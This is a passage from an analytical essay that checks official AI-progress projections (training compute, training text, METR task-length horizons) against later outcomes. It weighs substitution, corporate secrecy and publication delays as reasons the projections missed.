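Something similar happened when developers were short of chips and turned to reinforcement learning. The largest training runs then grew more slowly than projected, while agents improved faster than projected.

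Of the candidate causes, only this kind of substitution would make projections of inputs and shortages too fast and projections of capabilities too slow. That makes it the most interesting explanation, but it was easy to construct after the fact. A better test is the revised forecast that text will run out around 2028, which should also prove too early if substitution is a general tendency.

### Secrecy

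When companies withhold figures, the measured outcome is lower than the true one, which makes a projection look too fast. The timing suggests that this effect is large here. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, the largest known training run grew 3.9x a year, almost exactly as projected, and disclosed training sets were slightly ahead of their trend in April 2025. Both records then stopped rising at about the time the leading companies stopped publishing the figures. The counts of models above the thresholds are affected by the same missing data.

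Even outsiders with privileged access can't always fill these gaps. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, though they could still publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That is a reasonable commercial motive, but it applies to the figures needed to score the compute projections.

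Secrecy can't explain why the official projection for agents was too slow. METR publishes time horizons only for models that are already public, and companies often have stronger ones in-house. Including those would make the measured horizons longer and the projection look even slower.

### Delay

Outsiders learn how much training compute a company used only some time afterward. When Epoch AI compared research spending at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai with their training runs, it matched the spending to models released one quarter later, because developers use the compute several months before release. If training compute grows 4x a year, a three-month delay means that the largest released model used about 30% less compute than the largest one already trained. Some runs that developers finished in 2026 will therefore not appear in any list until 2027.

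Measuring time horizons takes time too. METR says that an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and its update log shows how much longer publication can take:

| Model | Released | METR published its horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
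| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |

If horizons double every four months, a 77-day delay makes the published record too low by a factor of about 1.5, unless METR has already published a result for an equally strong model.

Publishing the official reports adds a further delay. In the late note on o3 at the front of the January 2025 report, Bengio wrote that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and reminded readers that AI had gained capabilities since the experts wrote their risk assessments. He also mentioned R1, which DeepSeek released that month. His warning about acceleration proved correct, but he gave no number, and the projections in the main text stayed the same.

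The Key Updates helped with this problem. The October 2025 update included GPT-5's time horizon about two months after METR published it, while the February 2026 edition gave almost the same figure after six months. If horizons double every four months, a two-month delay makes a figure too low by a factor of 1.4, and a six-month delay by a factor of 2.8. But *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) covered safeguards and companies' safety frameworks, so it gave no new trend figures that November.

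Delay only partly excuses the February edition's seven-month doubling time. The experts used evidence from before December 2025, so they could not include the revised, faster trend that METR published on 29 January. But Kwa et al. and ryan_greenblatt had already reported faster doubling for recent models, so the experts could have given a range of four to seven months.

### Were developments "largely" consistent?

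In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that developments since the previous edition of their report had "largely remained consistent" with the rapid trajectories it described. They noted that AI systems had become more capable, cheaper and more widely used, that agents could carry out longer tasks, and that companies had announced huge investments in data centres. They did not compare any of the earlier projections with an outcome.

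We can do that for December 2025, when their evidence ends:

| Projected growth | Level implied by December 2025 | Largest known | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, 4x a year from GPT-4 | 9.1 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.55 |
| Training compute, 4x a year from Gemini Ultra | 8 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 0.63 |
| Training text, 2.5x a year from Qwen2.5 | 54 trillion tokens | 36 trillion tokens | 0.67 |

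All three shortfalls are smaller than a factor of two, and secrecy could account for them, so "largely" was a fair description. It was also an easy standard to meet, because in January 2025 Bengio and colleagues had written that future advances could be anything from slow to extremely rapid, and they had not projected time horizons.

The verdict also leaves out a change in how the progress came about. Elsewhere in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues explain that improvements increasingly came from post-training and from using more computing power while a model answers. AI progressed about as rapidly as the earlier edition had suggested, but larger training runs contributed less to that progress. An official using the verdict to plan for data centres would have needed to know about this change.

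### Forecasts in other fields

Reviewers in other fields have had more projections to check and have not found a common direction of error. Hausfather and colleagues checked 17 temperature projections, of which seven missed the observed warming. Four of those were too warm and three were too cool. Farmer and Lafond tested a statistical model on 53 technologies. The model treats errors in both directions as equally likely, and its error bars were reliable, which would be unlikely if most of the forecasts had erred in the same direction.

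The US Energy Information Administration repeatedly projected slower growth in renewable energy than occurred. But it made the same assumption about expiring tax credits in edition after edition, so the misses are closer to a single error than to many independent ones. The same caution applies to the AI reports, which repeated growth rates from the same two research groups.

### Different quantities instead of bias

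Perhaps there is no bias to explain. The compute projection concerns a single training run, usually at a company that keeps its size secret. The time-horizon projection concerns tidy tasks that outsiders can give to any public model. If we replace either quantity with a close relative, the direction of the error changes:

| Projected trend | Quantity scored so far | Log score | Related quantity | Log score |
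|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute grows about 4x a year | Largest training run, compared with GPT-4 | −0.21 | OpenAI's total capacity, 2023 to 2025 | +0.02 |
| Task length doubles every seven months | METR's tasks, 50% success, February 2026 | +0.59 | Work by OpenAI's staff, 80% success, September 2026 | −0.70 |

The last figure uses the official path for 80% success, which reaches one hour in about September 2026, and Naam's central estimate of 12 minutes for work inside OpenAI. The gap is wider for more aggressive projections. Naam compared the same models on both measures and found that the time horizons inferred from test scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, the ratios were 111 and 114.

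The scores for compute and task length also lack a common unit. Fithian found that a tenfold increase in time horizon can be easy or hard for AI models depending on where it starts. So a fourfold error in task length and a fourfold error in FLOP aren't equal mistakes about AI progress, and their average would have no clear meaning.

This reading fits the evidence at least as well as a general bias does. But it doesn't explain the error in the time-horizon projection, which Bengio and colleagues explicitly limited to "well-scoped" software tasks. METR's tests consist mainly of such tasks, and progress on them was far faster than the seven-month trend implied.
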